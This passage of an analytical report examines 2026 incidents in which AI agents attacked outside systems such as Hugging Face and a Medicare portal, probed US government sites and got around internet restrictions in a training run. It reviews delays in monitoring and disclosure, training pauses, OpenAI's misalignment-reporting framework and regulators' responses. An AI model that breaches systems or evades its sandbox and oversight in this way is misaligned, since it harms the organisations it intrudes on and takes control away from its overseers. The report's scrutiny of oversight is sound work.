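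Monitoring worked on 19 July, when an alert led staff to start stopping tests, and on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. But the September run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the alert was serious enough to fall under the 30-minute limit OpenAI had set in August, they exceeded it by at least two hours.

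### What victims, researchers and regulators contributed

Hugging Face was the first to publicly disclose the attack on it, and a moderator of the German wiki noticed the strange posts in June and began deleting them. But Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it. Services Australia, which runs the portal, passed OpenAI's email to the national cybersecurity centre on 15 September, five days after receiving it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. A government taskforce is now examining why official systems missed the intrusion.

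Outside researchers discovered things that OpenAI hadn't announced. A group led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on the wiki by reconstructing deleted pages from its edit history, which didn't require OpenAI's permission. Transluce, later one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this when the Los Angeles Times published *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). By contrast, METR and Redwood could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited them in afterwards.

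Regulators acted even later. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. California opened an investigation in September and sued in November. None of these steps could have shortened the delays in the table, because officials were responding to what companies, victims and researchers had already made public.

Existing rules fitted these events poorly. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the US "wouldn't actually cover these events". The Next Web notes that the EU code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly count as either.

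### Safety chiefs, boards and trustees

The people with the most formal responsibility are the hardest to find in the record. OpenAI's account of the attack is signed with the company's name and mentions no safety chief, Safety Advisory Group or board committee. This omission isn't evidence that they did nothing, because OpenAI had little reason to describe a board meeting in a technical account, and the SSC could have pressed for a pause in private. Testimony or minutes would be much better evidence of what they did, and California's lawsuit may produce some.

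Even if the SSC stayed out of the matter in July, the fault might lie with its uncertain power over internal tests rather than with its members. OpenAI reorganised the safety chief's post in the same month as the attack, and the dispute over its Preparedness team followed. Outsiders can't easily tell who should have received the warnings at each stage.

The short news reports of Anthropic's incidents also do not reveal what its trustees did about them. It is on record that they left a board seat empty that summer, but this does not show whether they questioned management or asked for a review.

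The evidence of inaction is stronger where someone considered a step and chose not to take it. OpenAI's on-call staff looked at the 27 June alert and let the test continue. If Reuters is right about the wiki, officials considered disclosure and decided against it. In both cases one can ask who had the authority to decide otherwise, which is impossible when the only evidence is that a name does not appear.

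### The training pauses

OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks before the Hugging Face attack became a scandal. The model had failed in new ways that tests before deployment hadn't caught, and OpenAI used those failures to design new tests. OpenAI described these events in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before it admitted responsibility for the attack.

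Its response to the attack went much further. It immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from working on tasks where they could run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The public learned of the pause on 18 August from a company post that described it in the past tense.

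OpenAI resumed work gradually, judging each workload separately against its new security requirements and giving priority to safety and alignment research. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. The post gave no score that would count as enough evidence and included no requirement for an outsider's agreement. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* post, two days after publishing its report on the attack.

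Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August, in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

On 25 September OpenAI began a second, broader halt, pausing training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times linked the halt to OpenAI's disclosure hours earlier that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. But OpenAI's own report, quoted in Business Standard, attributed it to the 20 September training run, which had disproved an assumption in the company's safety case.

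This time the conditions for resuming were more specific. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its controls, and then attack its own systems further to look for other gaps. It also said it wouldn't resume training the model involved. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the conditions. It expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

It is less clear when this pause ended. OpenAI published safety information for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, but it could have trained both before the pause. OpenAI's *Safety* page also lists Control Room, a system introduced on 9 November for tracking and stopping AI workloads. If Control Room makes clear who can stop a run, it would address the confusion that delayed staff by two and a half hours in September.

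Company posts announced the August and September pauses without naming the person who ordered them. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was reported three days after the September halt, also without naming the person who made it.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases where models act against their developers' intentions. It came with six reports, the oldest about an incident in October 2025. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it had often waited until it could report several cases together.

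Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible incident. Safety and alignment staff then assess what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether the public should know. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

- OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days.
- It aims to publish cases that need a minor investigation within 12 business days.
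- Complex cases, including those that may require notice to outsiders, have no fixed timetable.

If someone at OpenAI had flagged the German wiki posts on 21 June and the 12-day limit had run from then, the public would have heard about them in early July, about two months before the researchers published.

OpenAI's reporting plan is weakest for serious incidents. The attack on Hugging Face would have gone into the track without a deadline, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), and the Medicare breach probably would have too. A company can warn a victim long before it is ready to publish, even though complex investigations take time and a premature report can be wrong or help an attacker. Kwon accepted this in October, when he told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even before it fully understood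 an incident.

The framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI's own staff apply it. The company called the six reports an initial set, not a full account of known cases, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of incidents it discloses. It has said it will work with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators on more objective criteria.

### Acting freely or under pressure

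Much of the public evidence came from the companies themselves. OpenAI searched its records back to November 2025 and found a breach that Australia had missed. By early October, according to Information Age, it had informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day on reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. If Johnston is right, American law required little of this. A company that wanted only to protect itself could have searched less thoroughly and given future plaintiffs less evidence to use. The pauses also delayed valuable research.

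OpenAI began its large review only after the Hugging Face attack. According to NDTV, the company acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them. Its September pause came after two months of public criticism, when California's investigation was already open.

The other developers' timing is harder to interpret. Anthropic disclosed its incidents nine days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack, Meta 15 days after, and Google in September. They may have discovered the incidents because the attack prompted them to look. KBC reports that Anthropic told the Australian inquiry it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the attack. The companies may instead have known for some time and decided that silence had become riskier than disclosure. Knowing when each company's leaders first learned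 of the incidents would help to settle this, and it matters more than when they announced them.

Pressure seems to have changed how quickly OpenAI disclosed incidents. Until mid-September, the company admitted them quickly when outsiders already knew and slowly when they didn't. Afterwards it disclosed the failed training run within five days, and in the week before the October hearing it told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. These are only a few cases, but they are consistent with a company that was not legally compelled to act and learned from public embarrassment what outsiders expected.

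A company that voluntarily adopted a faster procedure can abandon it once the embarrassment fades. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents. A legal deadline would bind them even if no victim had noticed the incident and no journalist was asking about it.
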